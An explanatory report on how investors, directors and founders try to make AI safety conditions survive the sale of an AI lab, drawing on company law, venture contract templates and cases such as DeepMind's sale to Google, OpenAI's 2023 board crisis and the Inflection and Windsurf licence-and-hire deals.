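# How investors and directors try to make safety conditions hold when an AI lab is sold

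## What a board seat gives an investor and what a sale takes away

Advanced AI companies often begin as small independent labs funded by outside investors, and some later sell themselves to a much larger company. Some founders and investors worry about what the technology could do, so they try to attach safety conditions to the investment or the sale. These are promises about how the lab or its owner will develop, review, control or use the lab's AI. Whether they hold after a sale depends a good deal on ordinary company law, because most of an investor's powers over a company come from owning part of it, and a sale ends that ownership.

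The best documented case is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in September 2010. Its early backers included Elon Musk, the venture firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, who also advised the company. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. The contracts have not been published, so most of what outsiders know about the safety terms comes from participants and from journalists, some of whom relied on unnamed sources. The price is also uncertain, with press reports ranging from $400 million to $650 million.

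This section uses the model forms of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture investors, in place of DeepMind's own investment contracts. They show roughly what investors in a start-up typically get. But they are recent US templates, full of blanks and optional clauses, and DeepMind was a UK company that raised its money more than a decade ago. The Singapore venture capital association (SVCA, 2025) describes the equivalent UK forms as neutral but increasingly influenced by US terms. The general structure of the NVCA forms is therefore probably a better guide to DeepMind's contracts than the details are.

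### Shares, seats and vetoes

A share carries a claim on the company's value and, normally, a vote. Under Delaware law, which governs the NVCA forms, each share has one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule, according to a note in NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*. A minority investor has too few votes to decide matters alone. Founders and employees usually own common stock, while venture investors buy preferred stock, which comes with extra rights.

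One of those rights is to be paid before the common holders when someone buys the company. Under the model charter, preferred holders receive either what they originally paid (or an agreed multiple of it) or what they would receive if their shares were common stock, whichever is larger. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for preferred shares that convert into 20% of the company, with a multiple of one. If a buyer pays $30 million, conversion would bring only $6 million, so the investor takes its $10 million back. If the buyer pays $400 million, the investor takes $80 million. An investor who delays a sale over safety therefore also delays its own payment.

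Investors with small stakes have little influence in shareholder votes, so they ask for a seat on the board. A private company's constitution normally leaves the running of the business to its directors, as Hogan Lovells' *Directors' duties under the Companies Act 2006* explains. Under NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), every shareholder who signs promises to vote for the person a minority investor names, for as long as that investor keeps a minimum holding. In the form's sample arrangement, the preferred holders elect one director, the common holders elect two, and all shareholders together elect the rest, so the investor's director has one vote among several. The other shareholders cannot remove that director without cause unless the investor asks them to. The investor cannot transfer the seat by selling its shares.

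A board observer attends meetings and receives the board papers but has no vote. NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), the template for an investors' rights agreement, also lets the company exclude the observer from a meeting or withhold documents if access would be likely to expose trade secrets or highly confidential information. In an AI lab, that exception could easily cover the training methods and test results that a safety-minded observer most wants to see.

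Information rights have a similar gap. The same form entitles larger investors to annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and the budget. They may also visit the premises, examine the books and question the officers. But the company need not create new information or reveal what it reasonably regards as a trade secret or confidential. These clauses don't require a report on safety testing, so an investor who wants one has to negotiate for it separately. Investors must also keep what they learn confidential and use it only to monitor their investment, and they waive the broader right to inspect company records that they would otherwise have under Delaware law.

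Protective provisions require the consent of a class of investors for certain decisions. In the NVCA charter, these decisions include mergers and other sales of the company, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*. Because the veto belongs to the class, an investor who holds most of the preferred stock can refuse a sale or ask for a safety condition in return for its consent, but an investor who holds a tenth needs the support of other holders.

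A drag-along right lets a stated majority force the remaining shareholders to join a sale. In the NVCA voting agreement, that majority can be a set percentage of the preferred stock plus most of the common stock held by founders and other key staff. Once these holders approve a sale, everyone else who signed must vote for it and, if the buyer is purchasing shares, sell on the same terms. They also give up the right to ask a court to value their shares and promise not to sue over the deal. If a shareholder does not vote within five business days of being asked, a proxy may vote the shares. Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, held in 2023 that a waiver of claims against directors in such a sale is enforceable, except for claims that the majority committed intentional wrongdoing.

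The form gives an unwilling seller some protection. The seller must receive the same payment per share as other holders of the same class of shares, and its liability is capped. But these protections don't cover what the buyer will do with the company, so an investor with 5% who distrusts the buyer's plans for the technology cannot refuse to sell.

### Whom a director serves

Under UK law, directors owe their duties to the company, even when an investor appointed them, and it is the company that can sue for a breach, as Hayleigh Southgate of the law firm Russell-Cooke explains. *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006) requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (its shareholders) as a whole. A director who followed an investor's instructions on a safety question without forming a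 view of the company's interest would breach this duty and the separate duty to exercise independent judgment.

Section 172 still leaves room for safety arguments. Directors must have regard to a decision's long-term consequences, its impact on the community and the environment, and the company's reputation. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) call the principle "enlightened shareholder value". Directors consider these factors when deciding how to benefit shareholders, not as competing aims. But if a company's purposes include something other than benefiting its members, the duty extends to achieving those purposes. A lab could in principle change what its directors have to pursue by writing a safety purpose into its constitution.

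Under Delaware law, the directors' task narrows once a company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, decided in March 1986, the state's Supreme Court held that directors then become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders" (quoted in Terrell, *Revlon in Review*, 2024). They must take reasonable steps towards the best price available, and long-term strategy comes second, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide*. Law Journal Newsletters (2009) reports a ruling in the Lyondell Chemical case that the duty applies only when the company embarks on a transaction that will change control, not merely when a bidder shows interest. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms That Asset Sales Can Trigger Revlon Review* (2025) shows that selling the assets and keeping the corporate shell does not by itself avoid the duty.

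Suppose two companies bid for a Delaware lab. One offers $500 million in cash, and the other offers $450 million in cash and a binding agreement on safety reviews. Directors of a conventional corporation may weigh outside interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). That connection is very hard to show when the stockholders are being bought out for cash, because they will have no stake in how the lab behaves after the sale. The practical risk of a lawsuit is smaller if a few founders and investors own nearly all the shares and agree on the lower bid. A safety promise that doesn't lower the price avoids the problem. Revlon is also a Delaware rule. DeepMind was a UK company, so its directors worked under section 172, which does not require an auction.

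A Delaware lab can give its directors more freedom to weigh interests other than the stockholders' by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the form as now prevalent in several industries, including AI. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Until recently, no court had issued a written ruling on how this requirement applies to a sale of control.

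The ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (29 July 2026), concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students. MPower was short of cash. Two of its lenders, which owned about 25% of its common stock, offered new money in return for the option to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round. Conversion would have raised their holding to about 85%. The directors the lenders had appointed recused themselves, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Other stockholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the claim. It held that a duty to seek the best price is incompatible with a statutory duty to balance three sets of interests, and that the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a price.

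On this reading, the directors of a public benefit corporation could take the $450 million bid if they were informed, had no personal stake and could show that they had weighed all three interests. The reading rests on one trial court decision, though, and Cooley notes that the court left open whether judges might apply an adapted form of closer scrutiny in a later case. The law also lets directors favour safety but gives the public no way to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, and in a private company only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty.

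### From offer to integration

A sale starts with an offer, often a short outline of price and main terms, and the board decides whether to negotiate. An investor's director has most influence at this stage, because the terms are still open and the buyer still wants a deal. The director loses that influence if the investor also has an interest on the buyer's side and the director has to stand aside, as the lenders' directors did at MPower.

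At signing, the parties commit to a purchase agreement. Investors with protective provisions give or refuse their consent around this point, and a majority with a drag-along right can make the other shareholders join the sale. Closing, when the buyer becomes the owner, may come weeks or months later, especially if regulators have to approve the deal. Integration follows and has no fixed end. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023, more than nine years after the purchase.

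Closing ends most of the rights the investor bargained for. The investor is paid for its shares and loses the votes and class veto attached to them. The NVCA voting agreement ends when the sale completes, except for the terms needed to carry out the drag-along. A shareholder forced to sell under the drag-along must also sign documents removing its board designees. Under the NVCA rights agreement, inspection and observer rights typically end at closing as well. The right to receive financial statements can survive if the investor is paid in something other than cash or publicly traded securities and the buyer does not supply comparable figures, but those statements reveal little about how a lab handles its most capable systems. The clause that ends these rights does not list the investor's duty of confidentiality, so a former investor may still have to keep what it learned confidential.

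Under the drag-along terms, a shareholder forced into a sale may have to end its investment contracts, but the form does not require it to end any other contract with the company or the buyer. A safety promise in a separate agreement is therefore more likely to survive the sale than one in the investment documents.

The buyer, as the only shareholder, now appoints the lab's directors and can remove them. Under section 172, those directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and the buyer is now the only member. Public benefit status offers little protection. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the special majority required to leave that status, so a sole owner can vote to abandon it. If the owner keeps it, nobody else holds the 2% of shares needed to sue to enforce it.

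### The kinds of safety condition

A safety condition meant to last beyond closing therefore needs a basis other than share ownership, usually a covenant. A covenant is a contractual promise, here by the buyer, to do or not do something after closing. Whether anyone can enforce it depends on how the parties draft it. These promises fall into four broad kinds, and a single sale can combine several.

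The simplest safety condition is a ban on certain uses, such as a promise that nobody will apply the lab's technology to weapons or surveillance. A buyer can agree to this relatively easily because it keeps control of everything else. But the ban's limits can be hard to define, since many people inside a large company handle general-purpose technology and the parties can disagree about what counts as a forbidden use.

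A review body is a panel that examines the lab's work, and it may be called an ethics board or safety board. It is not a board of directors, and it has only the powers that the contract or the company gives it. It may be able to stop a project or only give advice. DeepMind set up an ethics board after Google bought it, and both companies declined to say who was on it.

Some conditions settle in advance who will decide whether to build, release or hand over a system above some level of ability. A buyer gives up more by accepting such a condition than by accepting a ban on weapons, because such a system may be the reason it wants the lab. The parties must also define a technology that does not exist when they sign.

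Structural independence limits the buyer most, because it takes away some of the owner's power over the lab's board. The lab keeps a separate legal form, or a board with some directors whom the buyer cannot appoint or dismiss. A use ban or a review body leaves the owner's power over the board intact and relies on the owner to keep its word. A buyer paying hundreds of millions of dollars for control has an obvious reason to refuse structural independence.

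## Winning safety commitments before any sale

An investor who wants a future buyer to accept safety conditions has the most leverage while the lab is independent and still needs money. The investor can pay in instalments and make each one depend on a safety step, such as hiring a safety team or letting outsiders test a new model. This gives the lab a reason to keep its promise until the last payment. After that, the investor has only the rights in the contract.

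Attaching safety conditions to funding works only if the lab needs that particular investor, because a lab with several willing funders can take the least demanding offer. An investor who withholds an instalment from a lab that is short of cash may also push it towards the sale the investor hoped to influence. The threat to withhold money is therefore most believable when the lab could survive without the payment, but that is also when the lab has the least reason to fear losing it.

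A board seat lasts longer than a payment schedule and lets the investor raise concerns before the lab settles on a plan. A board observer can also raise concerns but has no vote. The investor can propose someone else for the seat. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had earlier backed DeepMind, led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. According to Semafor, he did not want the seat himself and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who later served on the board. A specialist may follow technical arguments that a general investor would miss, though Tallinn could not tell Muehlhauser how to vote once he was a director. Tallinn also had doubts about the investment itself, because another lab would increase competition and could speed up AI development.

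### A veto over the sale

A veto gives an investor more power than a board seat, but a small investor usually shares the veto with everyone else who holds the same class of stock. Suppose founders and staff hold 60% of a lab's shares, investor A holds 25%, a safety-minded investor B holds 10%, and a few small investors hold 5%. The investors' 40% is preferred stock, and a sale needs the consent of the preferred holders. Within that class, A has 62.5% of the votes (25 out of 40), B has 25%, and the small investors have 12.5%.

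| Consent required from the preferred holders | Who can approve a sale without B | How B can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | A alone (62.5%) | Persuade A to refuse |
| Two-thirds | A and the small investors (75%) | Persuade the small investors, or A, to refuse |
| More than 75% | Nobody | Refuse |

B can therefore block a sale alone only if the threshold is above 75% or B has its own separate veto. The two-thirds rule still helps B, because A can no longer approve a sale by itself. If B and the small investors both refuse, they together hold 37.5% of the class and the sale fails. B needs to persuade only the small investors, who own just 5% of the company, and that may be much easier than persuading A.

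DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists Founders Fund III, a fund run by Peter Thiel's venture firm, with 1,799,861 preferred shares. The company's accounts for the period to 30 September 2011 give a total of 2,996,998 preferred shares, so the fund held about 60% of them. If the preferred shareholders had a vote on a sale, the fund could have carried a majority vote alone but would have needed other holders to reach two-thirds.

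A high threshold can stop protecting B when the lab raises more money. Suppose the threshold is 80% and B holds 25% of the class, so B can block a sale. The lab then issues 40 new preferred shares for every 100 existing shares of all kinds. If the new shares vote with the old ones, B's stake in the class falls to 12.5%, and the other holders, with 87.5%, can approve a sale without B. New shares would not weaken a veto granted to B by name, although later investors might refuse to invest unless it is removed.

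B also has to check the veto against the drag-along right. If the founders and A can trigger the drag-along together, B may already have promised to vote for any sale they approve. One solution is a clause that limits the drag-along to buyers who have accepted certain safety terms.

The founders and A have good reason to resist a personal veto, since B could use it to hold out for a better price. They may more easily accept a narrower right that lets B refuse only a buyer who rejects safety terms the shareholders agreed on in advance. B could not then refuse a buyer for a reason nobody had foreseen.

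### DeepMind's investors and directors

An investor who can't get a veto has to persuade the people who hold the votes. At DeepMind, those people had quite different reasons for being involved.

According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis wanted to reach Thiel and spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that Thiel funded. He spoke there in August 2010, and Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Thiel believed in highly capable AI, but he had told the same conference in 2009 that his main fear was that it would arrive too slowly, not that robots would rise up. DeepMind's largest outside investor was therefore not an obvious ally for someone who wanted to slow a sale over safety.

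Elon Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out to be dangerous, and not for a financial return. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival, so safety was very likely part of his motive. Little is publicly known about why Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests for the businessman Li Ka-shing, took part.

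Companies House, the UK's company register, lists when each director joined and left. It does not record which investor, if any, appointed a director, so the last column of the table comes from other sources.

| Director | Period on the board | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | December 2010 to January 2014 | Founder |
| Luke Nosek | February 2011 to January 2014 | Founders Fund |
| David Gammon | February to December 2011 | Unclear |
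| Shane Legg | December 2011 to January 2014 | Founder |
| Mustafa Suleyman | December 2011 to January 2014 | Founder |
| Jaan Tallinn | December 2011 to January 2014 | Investor |
| Bart Swanson | June 2013 to January 2014 | Unclear |

Tallinn was a full director of DeepMind for just over two years, though accounts of the company often describe him as an investor and adviser. He is a former "investor director", according to his biography at the Future of Life Institute. By his own account, his fund missed the first funding round and ended up with about 1% of the company. His seat shows that a lab can give a small investor a place on the board if it wants to.

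The register doesn't list Musk as a director. It omits observers and informal advisers, so it can't show whether he or Horizons Ventures had a lesser role. It also doesn't show whether Gammon or Swanson represented an investor on the board.

Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that a DeepMind spokesperson said Nosek represented Founders Fund and the founders always held a majority on the board. But for most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder among three directors, and from June 2013 the board had three founders and three other directors. The claim could still be right if Gammon and Swanson were the founders' choices, or if the company's rules gave the founders extra votes.

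Pulse Nigeria found from a later annual return that Founders Fund owned 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or about 27%, by the time of the sale. That was more than any single founder held, but less than the three founders' combined 31%. Musk's trust had 505,051 shares, or about 3%. Founders Fund had a lot to lose from a delay, because its shares were worth around $164 million at the reported price of $600 million. Hodson puts the return for early investors at 5,000%.

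DeepMind's founders negotiated its sale to Google. Hodson, whose article relies largely on anonymous sources, writes that Hassabis spent much of 2013 on the terms. Tallinn was a director throughout that year, but he told The Guardian in 2017 that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations" (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*). He believed that DeepMind had turned down a higher offer partly because Google promised an ethics and safety board, but he did not claim any part in winning that promise.

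The best evidence on DeepMind suggests that the founders secured the safety terms. Tallinn may have influenced them earlier, through two years of board meetings and private conversations, but such persuasion leaves little evidence. Persuasion would have been a sensible approach for someone with 1% of the shares. The founders had nearly a third of the shares and at least half the board seats. They could also refuse to work for a buyer they disliked, which no investor could do.

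### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

The clearest public record of a funder seeking a board seat for safety reasons comes from OpenAI, then a non-profit with no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director.

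OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general funding and closer involvement. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment (research into making AI systems do what people intend), basic research, and the analysis of future policy problems. The published summary does not describe these priorities as obligations on OpenAI. It includes no safety standard for the lab to meet and no event that would stop the payments. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years, partly to judge whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

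Outsiders can't answer that question with much confidence. Karnofsky was in a position to be heard, since OpenAI listed him as one of four directors after Musk left in 2018. By 2020 he was one of eight, according to the tax filing that Loeber reproduces in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, so his share of the vote had halved.

Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a large part of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought this had been important. He gave no example of a decision that had changed because he was there. Critics argue that the grant helped a company that was speeding up AI and so leaving less time to prepare for it. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, but he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. Neither side can easily prove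 its case, because board discussions are confidential and nobody knows what the other directors would have done without him.

The seat also depended on Karnofsky's personal circumstances. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The siblings later helped found Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing the conflict. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September, as Loeber records, so it still had a member with similar concerns. But the published terms of the grant include no right to choose Karnofsky's successor, so Open Philanthropy probably had to rely on the other directors' goodwill.

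### How OpenAI's board lost to an investor without a seat

Toner was still a director two years later, when the board tried to use its strongest power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. By then the non-profit controlled a for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone who stood to lose money, an arrangement that a safety-minded investor might have thought ideal.

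But the board was divided. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, relays a New York Times account that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace members who had left. Only six directors remained. On 17 November 2023, four of them (Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune.

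The directors did not present the dismissal as a dispute about a dangerous product, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. The episode still matters for safety conditions, because a board that can't uphold a dismissal would also struggle to enforce an unpopular decision about a model.

Microsoft could respond without a vote. On 20 November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of OpenAI's employees. Many employees also had money at stake because they had expected to sell some of their shares at a reported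 valuation of about $86 billion.

The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company might have had almost no staff left. Late on 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft's influence is hard to separate from the employees'. The staff's threat to leave was believable because a rich company had offered to hire them all, and the offer mattered because nearly all of them said they would accept it. The practical lesson for a safety-minded investor is that keeping commercial investors off the board does not make the board independent of them if they supply the lab's money and computing power and can hire its people.

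### Deals that avoid a sale

Four months later, Microsoft began hiring from another lab, Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Suleyman had co-founded Inflection after leaving Google in 2022. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that he would run its consumer AI business and that his co-founder Karén Simonyan and several colleagues would join him. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees eventually moved to Microsoft, which also licensed Inflection's models. Press reports, which relied on unnamed sources, put the total payment at about $650 million.

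This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which the larger company gets the technology and the people without buying the lab. Such a deal can avoid an investor's veto because of how contracts usually define a sale. The definition in the NVCA model charter covers mergers and any sale, lease or exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets. Under a non-exclusive licence, the lab still owns its technology and can license it to others. The employees resign and take new jobs, and the shareholders keep their shares. As a result, a class veto over a sale may never apply, and neither may a safety condition that takes effect only when someone buys the company.

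Investors still have some power in such a deal. The lab's board normally has to approve a licence of this size, so an investor's director gets a vote. The model charter also requires the preferred holders to consent to most dividends and share buybacks, which are common ways of passing the money on to shareholders. But by that stage the staff have already decided to leave, and an investor who objects is refusing its own payment.

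Inflection's investors, including Microsoft itself, had little financial reason to object. They would reportedly get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, a poor return for venture capital but much better than owning a lab that had lost its researchers.

The fate of Inflection's safety commitments is less clear. The company was a public benefit corporation, and in July 2023 it had joined six other companies, including Microsoft, in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Inflection kept both its legal status and its commitments, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. The employees who left for Microsoft joined a company that had made the same commitments but did not take on Inflection's duty to weigh a public benefit. Inflection's investment contracts are not public, so any safety promises it made to its investors are unknown. Such promises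 would have bound Microsoft only if Microsoft had agreed to them.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger under UK competition law, and then cleared the deal. Regulators can evidently treat a deal as a merger even when it isn't structured as one, but that decision didn't give Inflection's investors a veto.

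Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a company that made AI tools for programmers. It took no stake in Windsurf, but paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. About half the money reportedly went to Windsurf's investors. Within days, another AI coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. An investor with a veto over a sale could have blocked Cognition's purchase, but by then Google already had the founders and the licence. Windsurf was not known for safety commitments of its own, so its case is better evidence about vetoes than about what happens to safety promises.

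A safety-minded investor can ask for a veto that explicitly covers licensing deals. It might apply to any licence of the lab's main technology to a large AI company, or to any licence to a company that is also hiring the founders or more than a quarter of the research staff. But even a well-drafted clause can't stop people from resigning, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

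The investor may have more leverage from the legal claims that such a hiring spree can create. About $30 million of Microsoft's reported payment was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. If a lab needs an investor's consent to waive such claims, the investor can ask the hiring company for safety terms in return.

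## Setting the conditions of a sale, as DeepMind did with Google

A large company that buys a lab outright needs the owners to sign, so the owners can ask for safety terms in return. DeepMind's founders did this in 2013, when both Google and Facebook wanted to buy their lab.

Google's interest may have started with DeepMind's own investors, including Elon Musk, who later tried to stop the sale. The travel blog View from the Wing describes a private flight in 2013 that Musk and Luke Nosek, the DeepMind director from Founders Fund, took with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page saw a clip of a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play the Atari game Breakout and had discovered the trick of tunnelling through the wall to bounce the ball around behind it. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, also describes Musk bragging to Page about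 his investment.

Google executives then flew to London, where Hassabis showed them the program, according to TIME. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Google was not doing that kind of work at the time. Alan Eustace, the senior vice president who led the trip, told the magazine that in their first conversation Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's effects on society before anyone invented it. Eustace assured him that Google had the same concerns.

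### The rival bidders and the price

Hassabis says he turned down a bigger offer from Facebook. One reason he gave TIME was that Google, unlike Facebook, was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the purchase. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby's book gives a different reason, that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis could have had both reasons, but the second is about whether Facebook would take the research seriously, and it would have counted against Facebook even if Zuckerberg had accepted every safety term.

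Musk was the third potential buyer. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, as reported by Fortune (2023), Musk and Page argued at Musk's birthday celebration in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans. Soon afterwards, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", as Business Insider quotes the book. Musk and Nosek tried to put together the money to buy DeepMind themselves, but the attempt never reached DeepMind's board. Nosek sat on that board, so a formal offer would have put him on both sides of the deal.

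The *Book review* dates Musk's attempt to early 2014 and describes it as a bid that DeepMind rejected. The two versions are consistent if Hassabis turned Musk down before there was a formal offer for the directors to consider. Accounts conflict on whether Musk would have given DeepMind more freedom than Google did. It is also unclear whether he could have paid, since Thiel had stopped putting money in and it looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough without him.

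Reports of what Google paid vary. The Information, a technology news site, put the price at more than $500 million on the day Google confirmed the purchase. Hodson gives $600 million, and The Guardian gives £400 million, which was about $660 million at the time. Part of the gap may come from how reporters counted money that the founders and staff would receive only if they stayed. Nobody has published a figure for Facebook's offer that would show how much the sellers gave up by refusing it.

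### What gave the founders bargaining power

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The *Book review* describes growing money problems that led to the sale. By late 2012, Thiel thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in again, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising.

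Both descriptions could be accurate. A lab can have enough cash for the next year but no way to pay for the computing power it will need after that. The cash gives founders bargaining power because they can walk away from a bad offer. But it doesn't let them stay independent for good, and a buyer who knows this can wait.

The founders also had leverage because what Google most wanted from DeepMind was its people. The lab had no major product, and its value lay in researchers Hassabis had recruited, who were loyal to him. Google would have gained much less from the purchase if the founders had refused to work for it.

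But the founders also wanted computing power that few buyers could supply. Hassabis chose Google mainly because he believed its promise to provide enough, according to the *Book review*. The safety terms were one reason among several, so DeepMind did not give up the difference between the two bids for safety alone.

Hassabis's phrase "very happy to accept" also has two possible explanations. Eustace's recollection suggests that Google agreed with the founders about the risks. But Google may also have expected the condition to require very little of it. In 2013 the technology that most worried the founders did not exist, so Google could promise to handle it carefully without changing anything it was doing. Probably both explanations are true to some degree. When a buyer agrees easily, the seller should ask more questions about what the buyer thinks it has agreed to.

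### The conditions and their wording

The Information first reported the safety terms on 26 January 2014, citing two people familiar with the deal. Google's announcement did not confirm them. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* pointed out that nobody outside knew who would sit on the board, how it would be organised or when anyone would consult it. TechYes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots* reported, citing The Information, that DeepMind had required the board as a condition of the deal.

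Later descriptions come from participants and writers who interviewed them. Mallaby described the terms in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) described a pledge that Hassabis won from Google. Some of these accounts mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.

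| Condition | Reported wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Review body | An ethics board to ensure the technology "isn't abused" | The Information, from two unnamed people |
| Review body | A joint Google and DeepMind board that would write rules for Google's use of the technology | TechYes, citing The Information |
| Review body | A "neutral ethics and safety board to oversee and consult DeepMind's future operations" | Jaan Tallinn, in The Guardian |
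| Review body | An "independent oversight committee" for AGI | Mallaby, as summarised by TBPN Digest |
| Ban on uses | "No weapons applications" | Mallaby, as summarised by TBPN Digest |
| Ban on uses | No use "for military or weapons purposes" | Perrigo, in his own words |
| Ban on uses | Red lines that include "surveillance and weaponry" | TIME, on red lines DeepMind has published |
| Separate operation | DeepMind would run as a "separate entity" | Hodson, without a stated source |
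| Intellectual property | Google could not take control of it unilaterally | Hodson, without a stated source |
| London base | Hassabis "has always insisted" on it | Hodson, who doesn't call it a contract term |

The bans differ enough to change what Google could do. If Google sold an army a program for planning deliveries of food and spare parts, it would break a ban on military purposes but probably not a ban on weapons. If it sold a police force a system for following people through a city, it would break only a ban on surveillance.

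It also matters whose conduct the ban covers. In his interview with Hassabis, Perrigo described a contract under which Google "wouldn't use" the technology for military purposes. Perrigo's introduction to the interview describes a wider promise, that DeepMind's AI would never be used in that way. Under the first wording, Google might argue that selling a service to an army is different from using it. Under the second, the customer's purpose determines whether the ban is broken. Google by then sold DeepMind's AI to armed forces, and Hassabis answered that he didn't think he had compromised and that the company had "updated things". He did not dispute that the contract existed, which is some evidence for a written ban but doesn't settle its wording.

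The evidence that the surveillance red line was a term of the sale is weaker. Hassabis says Google accepted DeepMind's red lines in 2014, and TIME says the red lines DeepMind has published include surveillance, but DeepMind could have added surveillance to its list after the sale.

"Separate entity" could also describe quite different arrangements. A company wholly owned by Google can still have its own legal form, accounts and offices. Hodson describes the intended result as access to Google's money and computing power "without losing control", but he also refers to DeepMind's "sole shareholder", who would normally appoint its directors. Press coverage at the time of the sale suggested less separation. According to TechYes, the news site Recode had reported that DeepMind's staff would report to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer. If so, the separation was more an understanding about daily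 work than a limit on Google's legal powers.

The descriptions of the review body differ on its membership and power. A joint board has members from both companies, while a neutral or independent one should have members who work for neither. A body that oversees and consults may have no power to stop anything. It is unclear from these descriptions what would happen if Google wanted to go ahead with a project and the board objected.

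### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's article in 1843 magazine, published five years after the sale, gives the most detailed account of the board's power. A person familiar with the transaction told him that Google and DeepMind had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the purchase. Under this agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it.

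Under the agreement Hodson describes, Google would own DeepMind and presumably decide what to do with its ordinary products, but the board would take over decisions about AGI if DeepMind ever built it. His source said that this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most valuable and potentially most dangerous work. It would have been an extraordinary concession by Google, because building AGI was DeepMind's whole purpose.

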